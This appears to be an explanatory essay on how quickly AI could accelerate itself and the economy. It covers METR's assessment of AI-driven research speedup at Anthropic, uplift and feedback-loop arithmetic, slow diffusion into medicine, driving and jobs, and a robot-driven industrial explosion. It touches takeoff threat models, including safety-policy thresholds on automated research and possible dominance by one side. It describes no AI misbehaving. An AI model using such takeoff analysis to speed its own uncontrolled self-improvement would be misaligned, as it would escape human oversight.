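METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, meaning the increase in pace rather than all progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, the increase is 0.9, of which AI supplies about 0.7 and other changes supply 0.2. By this arithmetic, progress would be about 1.7 times as fast as before if AI were the only change, and a little over a third of the company's current progress depends on AI.

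A company might also accelerate by spending more on training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident higher spending didn't explain the acceleration. Factors other than AI probably did influence the original increase in late 2025, so METR's 80% applies to the pace in October 2026, not to the whole year.

The public can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR reported that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together.

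Outsiders can see a benchmark trend and argue about how to fit it, but because of the redactions they have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

Anthropic's own statements make independent access look valuable. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

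The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless as a measurement, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and automation must plausibly be the reason. In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

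Some specialists had expected a much smaller speedup. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much more in three steps. Cotra is employed by METR but didn't work on the assessment or see its unredacted version.

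The first step is to separate software progress from hardware progress. The growth of training compute hasn't sped up enough to explain the change, so software must account for the whole acceleration. If software used to supply half of all progress, it has to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 3 × ½ + ½ = 2. If it used to supply two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 times because METR's figure is uncertain and AI may not have caused all the acceleration.

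The second step separates the contribution of researchers from that of experiments. Both help produce better algorithms, and Cotra assumes they matter equally. In the standard formula, doubling both would double the rate of discovery, while doubling only one would multiply it by the square root of 2. To make software progress 2–3 times faster through labor alone, AI must therefore multiply the work of researchers by the square of that, or 4–9 times.

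Changing the weights has a large effect:

| Speedup of software progress | Uplift needed if labor has two-thirds of the weight | Half | One-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |
| 2.5 times | 4 | 6.3 | 16 |
| 3 times | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes software progress at double speed for a year uses up two years' worth of easy ideas but adds only one year's worth of staff and hardware, so AI has to make up the difference. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that staff and experimental compute each grow about threefold a year. With those figures and equal weights, an uplift that starts at 4 must reach about 8 after four months and 36 after a year just to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra doesn't use these numbers, but concludes from the same reasoning that several months of faster progress have probably raised the necessary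 uplift to about ten.

Cotra compares an uplift of ten to living in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way and repeat one another's work. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close.

I think that agreement is weak support, because the survey answers are unreliable and the calculation could easily have produced 5 or 25. The calculation also assumes that AI speeds up only people. If AI also writes training code that runs faster, experiments take less compute and the same progress requires a smaller uplift. Under any of these assumptions, though, an uplift of two is nowhere near enough for AI to double the pace of progress by helping researchers.

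### Can AI help with the whole job?

A tenfold uplift would require AI to help with almost everything researchers do. Even if AI did 90% of their work 20 times as fast, the uplift would be only about sevenfold.

The evidence on individual research skills is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimize something, such as the speed of a program, but still fail most complex debugging problems. Optimization suits AI because each attempt produces a score. A bug in a large training run may show up only as slightly worse results days later, with many possible causes.

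AI has improved at choosing what to do next. When Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on decisions in AI research, its 2025 models did better half of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. However, the comparison used decisions that somebody had already identified, and noticing that there is a decision to make can be the hard part of an open-ended project.

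Other studies tested larger pieces of research. In a study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, specialists rated AI's research ideas highly compared with those of human experts. But an idea that looks excellent on paper can fail when somebody tries it. Trehan and Chopra had AI attempt four research projects on its own and found weaknesses in its taste (its sense of which questions are worth pursuing) and in its execution.

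AI agents can also run out of improvements when they work alone. Cunningham and his METR colleague Manish Shetty compare an agent to someone picking apples, who quickly collects the fruit within reach and then gains very little from extra hours without a taller ladder. A better model, or a person with a new idea, might make further improvements possible.

None of this rules out a large speedup. Researchers can spend less time on the tasks that AI does badly, or have it try 100 ideas instead of choosing the best one themselves. The second approach uses computing power, so it works best for ideas that need little of it to test.

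### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

A company can double its pace by adopting AI without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. If the AI never became more helpful, the company would get only a one-time boost. An explosion depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research.

Cunningham and colleagues measure this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities of its links. If algorithms that are 1% better make AI 0.5% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable finds improvements 1.2% faster, the loop has a strength of 0.5 × 1.2, or 0.6. If any link has an elasticity of zero, for example because every discovery has to wait for an experiment, the loop has a strength of zero.

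The strengths of separate loops add up. Existing algorithms also directly affect the search for new ones, and if this second loop had a strength of 0.3, the total would be 0.9. The growth rate rises only if the total is above 1, because algorithms that are 1% better must gain 1% more each month to keep growing at the same percentage rate. At 0.9, the growth rate would fall. If AI became more useful and the 1.2 rose to 1.6, the total would be 1.1 and the growth rate would rise.

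To apply this to real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three numbers whose product must exceed 1.

- **The return to research** is the ratio r from the standard growth equation. They set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year.
- **The response of capability to better algorithms** is about 6.5. In practical terms, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score.
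- **The response of research to capability** is the percentage by which one extra ECI point raises total research effort. This is the number that nobody knows well.

The third number has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. With a return to research of 1, each doubling of efficiency must also double research effort to keep up with the rising difficulty. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, and 4.5 gains of 15% compound to roughly double the effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

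The estimate of 9% per point comes from a longer comparison, between Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, which equals 16 compounded gains of about 9%. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort only about 1.5 times. If staff and hardware stopped growing, each doubling would take roughly a third longer than the last.

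Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is probably exaggerated, which would make the true figure lower than 9%. Researchers' labor is also only one part of research effort, which would lower the figure further. But two other uncertainties could reverse their conclusion.

One is the growth of algorithmic efficiency. They use threefold a year, but also cite an estimate of tenfold for all improvements together, including those made after the main training run. With the same growth in inputs, the tenfold figure would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold from 15% to 7%, so 9% would be enough.

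The other is that an average can hide a rising trend. If AI contributed nothing to research over the first 8 of those 16 points, and the whole fourfold uplift came with the last 8, the average would still be 9% per point. But each of the later points would add 19%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the response is probably increasing. Their calibration also leaves out the slower loop that runs through revenue and new chips.

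### Why does Naam find a much larger gap?

The loop would need to be only about 1.7 times as strong to get from 9% to 15%. Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that it would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong, though his chart of the loop's strength links to the same model.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the third number, based on spending, and it produces exactly that range. Older studies imply that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies of an AI. If a company divides its budget sensibly, 1% more copies raises research effort by 1% multiplied by the copies' share of the research budget. With a share of 10%, each ECI point adds 1.5–3% to research effort. The threshold of 15% is 5 to 10 times as high.

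The match suggests Naam may have reasoned in a similar way, but the 10% is only an illustration. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for research compared with salaries and experiments. By this method, even the higher value for an ECI point would meet the threshold only if running AI took up half the research budget.

The spending method probably gives too low a figure when AI is improving quickly, because budgets lag behind usefulness. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in six months suggests that companies were still adjusting their budgets. The survey method probably gives too high a figure, because people overestimate how much AI helps them. The true figure could easily be between 3% and 9%. The loop would then still be too weak, unless the threshold is much lower than 15% or the recent gains are much larger than the average.

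Naam is also doubtful because he thinks keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Cotra agrees that ideas are getting harder to find, but argues that if progress has doubled anyway, AI must be helping enormously. Their disagreement therefore depends partly on whether progress has accelerated. In September 2026, Naam saw no sign of a runaway. METR's finding doesn't prove that there is one, but it makes it harder to argue that AI has only kept progress at its old pace. Naam also warned that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

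### What changes with METR's result?

Cunningham and colleagues published their estimate on September 15 and Naam published his on September 27, both too early to use METR's assessment. Cotra's calculation came out the day after that assessment, and the AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts to earlier dates. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027. These new estimates of uplift and dates don't directly measure how much an extra ECI point adds to research.

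Substituting Cotra's figure gives a rough idea of what it would mean for the loop. The table spreads different uplifts over the same 16 points. The last column gives labor half the weight in research, as Cotra does.

| Researcher uplift | Gain per ECI point if uplift applies to all research | Gain per ECI point if labor has half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 4 | 9% | 4% |
| 10 | 15% | 7% |

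A tenfold uplift reaches the original threshold only if it applies to experiments as well as people. At half weight, it gives 7%, which is below the figure Cunningham and colleagues used, because they counted the fourfold uplift in full. Anthropic's latest internal models presumably score higher than Opus 4.8, which would spread the gain over more points and lower the figures in both columns.

But these averages still include the early models, which barely helped. If most of the uplift came in the past year, the latest points add much more uplift than the average point, and the loop could already be above the threshold. Cotra's subtitle describes the extreme case, in which naively extrapolating compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. To test that, Anthropic would have to measure how much each new model speeds up its research compared with the previous model, rather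 than with no AI.

METR's index also can't measure the cost of using AI for research it can already do, and that cost was the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations.

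## How quickly do new capabilities change the economy and the physical world?

New AI abilities can change software and mathematics within days. They take years to change medicine, transport and manufacturing, and by late 2026 they had barely affected overall US productivity. The delay depends mostly on how much testing, equipment and permission a use of AI needs. AI could therefore improve very quickly inside a few companies while most of the world changed little, at least until AI could do the work needed to deploy it.

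### Software and mathematics

A model that can find a proof has an effect almost at once, because a proof doesn't require a factory. About 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Computers can also verify a proof quickly if it is in a form they can check. But mathematicians need much longer to understand the new proofs and build on them.

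Software is nearly as fast. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Binder (2026) also notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because the models had become so good at hacking.

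Even in software, people and their habits add delays. Software makers have been disclosing far more security flaws than before, but a fix doesn't protect users until they install it.

### Drugs and laboratories

AI can design a drug much faster than doctors can test it. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a molecule that blocks it. After about 18 months, this produced a candidate drug, rentosertib, in early 2021. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reported results from patients more than four years later.

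The trial gave 71 patients one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 milliliters in the 18 people on the highest single dose, and fell by 20 milliliters in the placebo group. That is encouraging, but groups this small can differ by chance, and it would take larger trials, lasting longer than 12 weeks, to show whether the drug keeps people alive.

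*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in the first stage of trials, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. In the second stage, which tests for signs that a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about average. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that AI is better at designing safe molecules than at predicting which ones will cure people.

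Laboratory work can go faster. In a self-driving laboratory, an AI chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the results go back to the AI. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that GPT-5 and an automated laboratory at the company Ginkgo Bioworks had tested more than 36,000 recipes for making a protein without living cells, and had cut the cost of production by 40% after six rounds. This problem suits automation better than a drug trial for a slowly progressing disease does, because thousands of small reactions can run side by side and each soon gives a number that the AI can use.

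### Driverless cars and robots

Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. By November 2026 Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than it would expect from comparable human drivers.

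On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

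A fleet of self-driving cars can be much safer than human drivers on average and still mishandle a rare situation that almost any person would understand. Because the cars share software, they can all make the same mistake, which gives regulators a reason to stop all of them at once. Shared software should also help Waymo recover, since a good fix can reach every car.

General-purpose robots are at a much earlier stage. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing because the robots couldn't do much useful work. Factories and other users bought about 570,000 robotic arms, a mature product whose output doubles only every eight years.

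Robot hardware is often good enough already. Binder points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. The machines lacked a cheap substitute for the human operator. AI-controlled robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. This is real progress, but such tasks are a small part of what a warehouse worker does.

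### An AI that prescribes acne cream

In regulated work, an AI may need permission for each new task. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Supervision loosens in stages (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

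The pilot's stages depend on the number of patients, so they could pass quickly. At 50 patients a day, the pilot would reach its final stage in ten days. Extending it to other diseases will probably take longer, because good results with acne cream are weak evidence that the AI would prescribe chemotherapy well. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications, but renewing a prescription is an easier decision than writing the first one.

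### Adoption, output and jobs

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) write that a technology with many uses usually gets better and cheaper first, then companies invest in it and adopt it, and productivity and employment change measurably only after that. The United States seems to be partway through the second stage. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was growing rapidly but most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

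In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Feng (2026) reports that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, sorts companies into three groups. Most haven't used AI on a large scale. Some have become less productive, because they pay people to work out how to use AI and have seen little benefit so far. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and gained a lot.

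AI has so far affected the US economy mainly through spending on data centers. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used a Federal Reserve model to simulate the economy with and without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. But about three-quarters of that spending went to imports, which don't count toward GDP, so it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Higher stock prices, which encourage shareholders to spend more, bring the total to about 0.6%.

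These figures measure the effect of buying AI equipment, not of using it. Other large construction projects would also give the economy a temporary boost, even if they weren't useful afterwards. Furman left productivity gains out of the simulation and called the signs of them "debatable and not large". In July he expected growth in output per hour of work to rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, and dismissed hopes of 10%. Output per hour would then double in 28 years instead of 47, while even Christiano's "slow" takeoff requires the economy to double in four years.

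Output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. But CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points to a stricter measure, which removes the effects of adding equipment and of making people and machines work harder. That measure grew by just 0.07%. Carollo and colleagues likewise think the recent pickup in productivity mostly has causes older than generative AI.

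The economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he saw a shift from experimenting with AI to putting it to practical use, though he wanted several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. He had found a small group of "power users" who finish in hours what used to take weeks.

A few companies can become much more productive while the national productivity figures barely change. If a tenth of the economy becomes 20% more productive over four years and the rest doesn't change, total productivity rises by 2%, or half a percent a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. A real acceleration that began in a few industries would therefore be slow to show up in the national figures.

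Call centers should be among the first workplaces to show an effect, since AI can already answer many customers' questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It fell year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without a year-over-year decline. In middle-income countries, call center employment grew along with other office work before ChatGPT, but since then only other office work has kept growing.

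About half of the people who leave call centers for other jobs in those countries move into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% move into better-paid work such as technical support or software.

Other reports seem to contradict this. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* describes overseas call center employment as still rising steeply. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, and the industry's trade association says it added about 60,000 that year. But that industry also includes office work besides call centers. And if companies move jobs from rich countries to the Philippines while employing fewer people overall, employment can rise there even as it falls worldwide. Revelio Labs'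 finding that the decline began in rich countries is consistent with this explanation.

Even the more pessimistic figures show a fall of about 2% a year, in a job that seems unusually easy to automate. A revised study by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no widespread loss of jobs across the US economy in August 2026, but it did find that an AI-related employment gap for young workers had widened to 19%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds signs that the effects fall mostly on the youngest workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Companies can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, so an early effect would probably appear among these workers.

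### Why new technologies spread slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates four steps. Invention produces a better AI method, and innovation turns the method into a product. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use the product. Diffusion is its spread through society, which may require new laws, new habits and new ways of organizing work. Better methods don't automatically speed up the later steps, so they think their argument would hold however fast the methods improved.

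Their main example is electricity, which did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little by adding electric power to existing factories. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines and learned to hire, train and manage workers differently. Each industry had to work this out by experiment.

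Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on the doctor's diagnosis.

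Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against judging diffusion by the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. They also doubt that AI can practice most real jobs the way it practices games. Driverless cars, for example, have to gain experience on real roads, where safety concerns limit how quickly testing can expand.

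### Could AI do the work of spreading itself?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful ones. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while hospitals still had no good AI tool for predicting sepsis. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. These people didn't need their employers to buy or install anything, because they could ask a chatbot for advice much as they would ask a colleague.

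The group cares most about how AI companies, governments and armed forces adopt AI during a takeoff. AI companies can use a new model as soon as they have trained it, and they face few regulatory barriers. The group accepts that there are more barriers in industry, especially where companies would have to build robots and refit factories.

Binder takes the argument further and expects diffusion to delay rapid growth by a few years at most. Electrification was slow because people had to redesign factories, learn new jobs and discover by trial and error what worked. An AI that could do everything a person can do could do that work too. Its arrival would be more like an influx of skilled workers, whom companies already know how to employ, than the arrival of a new machine they have to learn to use, such as the car.

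The reply is strong only for AI that can do whole jobs. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems weren't close to this, and that his attempts to automate his own job had failed. If an AI can do 80% of a job, people have to reorganize the other 20% around it, much as factory owners had to reorganize around electric motors. Extra workers also don't remove every delay. They couldn't have finished Insilico's 12-week trial in a week, and a staff shortage wasn't why California closed its freeways to Waymo.

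The dispute over driving is about how much experience an AI needs. The AI Futures Project points out that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice, so no law of nature requires decades of testing. An AI that learned as efficiently as a teenager could go through many rounds of improvement quickly. But learning to drive is different from proving that you can drive safely. Regulators license a teenager after a short test because they have long experience of how human drivers behave. They may want millions of miles of evidence from an unfamiliar kind of driver, however quickly it learned.

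### Faster AI research, ordinary progress elsewhere

An explosion in AI research might not produce an AI that can do whole jobs, because the feedback loop requires only the narrow ability to find better algorithms, not skill at nursing, negotiating or repairing pipes. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, those broader abilities don't necessarily improve faster when AI research speeds up.

Algorithmic efficiency could grow faster while AI's ability at ordinary work grows more slowly. In an example with invented numbers, efficiency grows by 10% a month and each 1% gain makes AI 0.5% better at ordinary work, so AI's ability at ordinary work grows by 5% a month. Then AI takes over the research, and efficiency grows by 20% a month. If each 1% gain now makes AI only 0.2% better at ordinary work, that ability grows by 4% a month.

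The benefit could shrink like this if ordinary work depends on experience nobody has recorded and results no program can score. Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible that existing methods can surpass people at optimizing algorithms but not at many other practical tasks.

They also allow that progress in mathematics and programming might eventually help with tasks that are harder to check. The most important spillover would be an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, because a shortage of recorded experience would then matter much less. The slower loop, in which revenue buys more chips and data, could also improve all of an AI's abilities. An AI company can grow this way long before AI has a visible effect on GDP, but only as fast as its suppliers can deliver.

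### Robots that build robots

If AI could do all human work, physical production might grow explosively. Binder calls this an industrial explosion, and his version assumes no new technology and no superintelligence. Building many more factories today would achieve little because nobody would be available to staff them. The economy therefore consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and uses most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. If factories could also produce the robots and computer chips to staff them, their owners could put far more of the output into expansion.

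A robot wouldn't have to be very cheap to be worth buying. If it cost $30,000 and worked around the clock in place of labor that costs $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

Binder estimates the speed of growth from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminum, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining smelters need. Other tables list the buildings and machines each industry uses. Binder uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate how fast all 402 industries could grow together while supplying one another's needs. The doubling time is how long the whole system takes to make a copy of itself.

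| Assumption | Time for physical output to double |
|---|---|
| Full automation, with 2017 production methods | About 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| People consume half of the output | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| First doubling, starting from today's economy | Several years |

The first doubling would take longer because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Robot builders would have to compete with everyone else for equipment and construction workers, so physical goods would at first become more expensive. Electricity production would take about four years to double, and another two to double again.

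Denain and Rivière looked at the first few years in more detail, imagining that demand for capable robots surges at the end of 2027. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, which takes at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. They would also need more reducers, the precision gears between a robot's motors and its joints. Current production of some types is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any.

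On these assumptions, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. That would be hundreds of times the output of 2025. But billions of people do physical work, and at a steady 10 million a year it would take a century to make a billion robots. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the expansion, and they leave out the help robots could give in building more robots. If Binder is right, that help would eventually make this large new industry grow explosively.

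Binder's calculation is good evidence that a shortage of metal, machines or energy wouldn't by itself prevent very rapid growth. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in mineral prices would do little harm. But Binder assumes that AI can run the mines and factories, so his calculation isn't evidence that it will soon be able to.

He also argues that a few tasks that only people can do wouldn't limit growth much. If people still had to do one task in 20 and machines did the other 19, production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. That works only if the people who lose their jobs can do the remaining task. A laid-off truck driver can't quickly replace a specialist in chipmaking equipment.

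Governments could also ban the robots. Binder replies that the profits would be so large that some country would allow them. Forethought, which interviewed him, reports an estimate of roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. But a permissive country would still need chips, machine tools and materials, and few countries make all of these. Until it could make its own, its suppliers would have some control over how fast it grew.

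Even the fastest version is slow compared with foom. When output doubles every year, it grows by about 1.3% in a week. An AI that went far beyond human ability in that week would end it with almost the same factories, power stations and robots it started with. Over several years, though, the same growth could decide which country or company dominates. A two-year head start would give one side four times the production of an otherwise equal rival, including its production of weapons, although the rival would have those two years to see the factories being built and decide how to respond.
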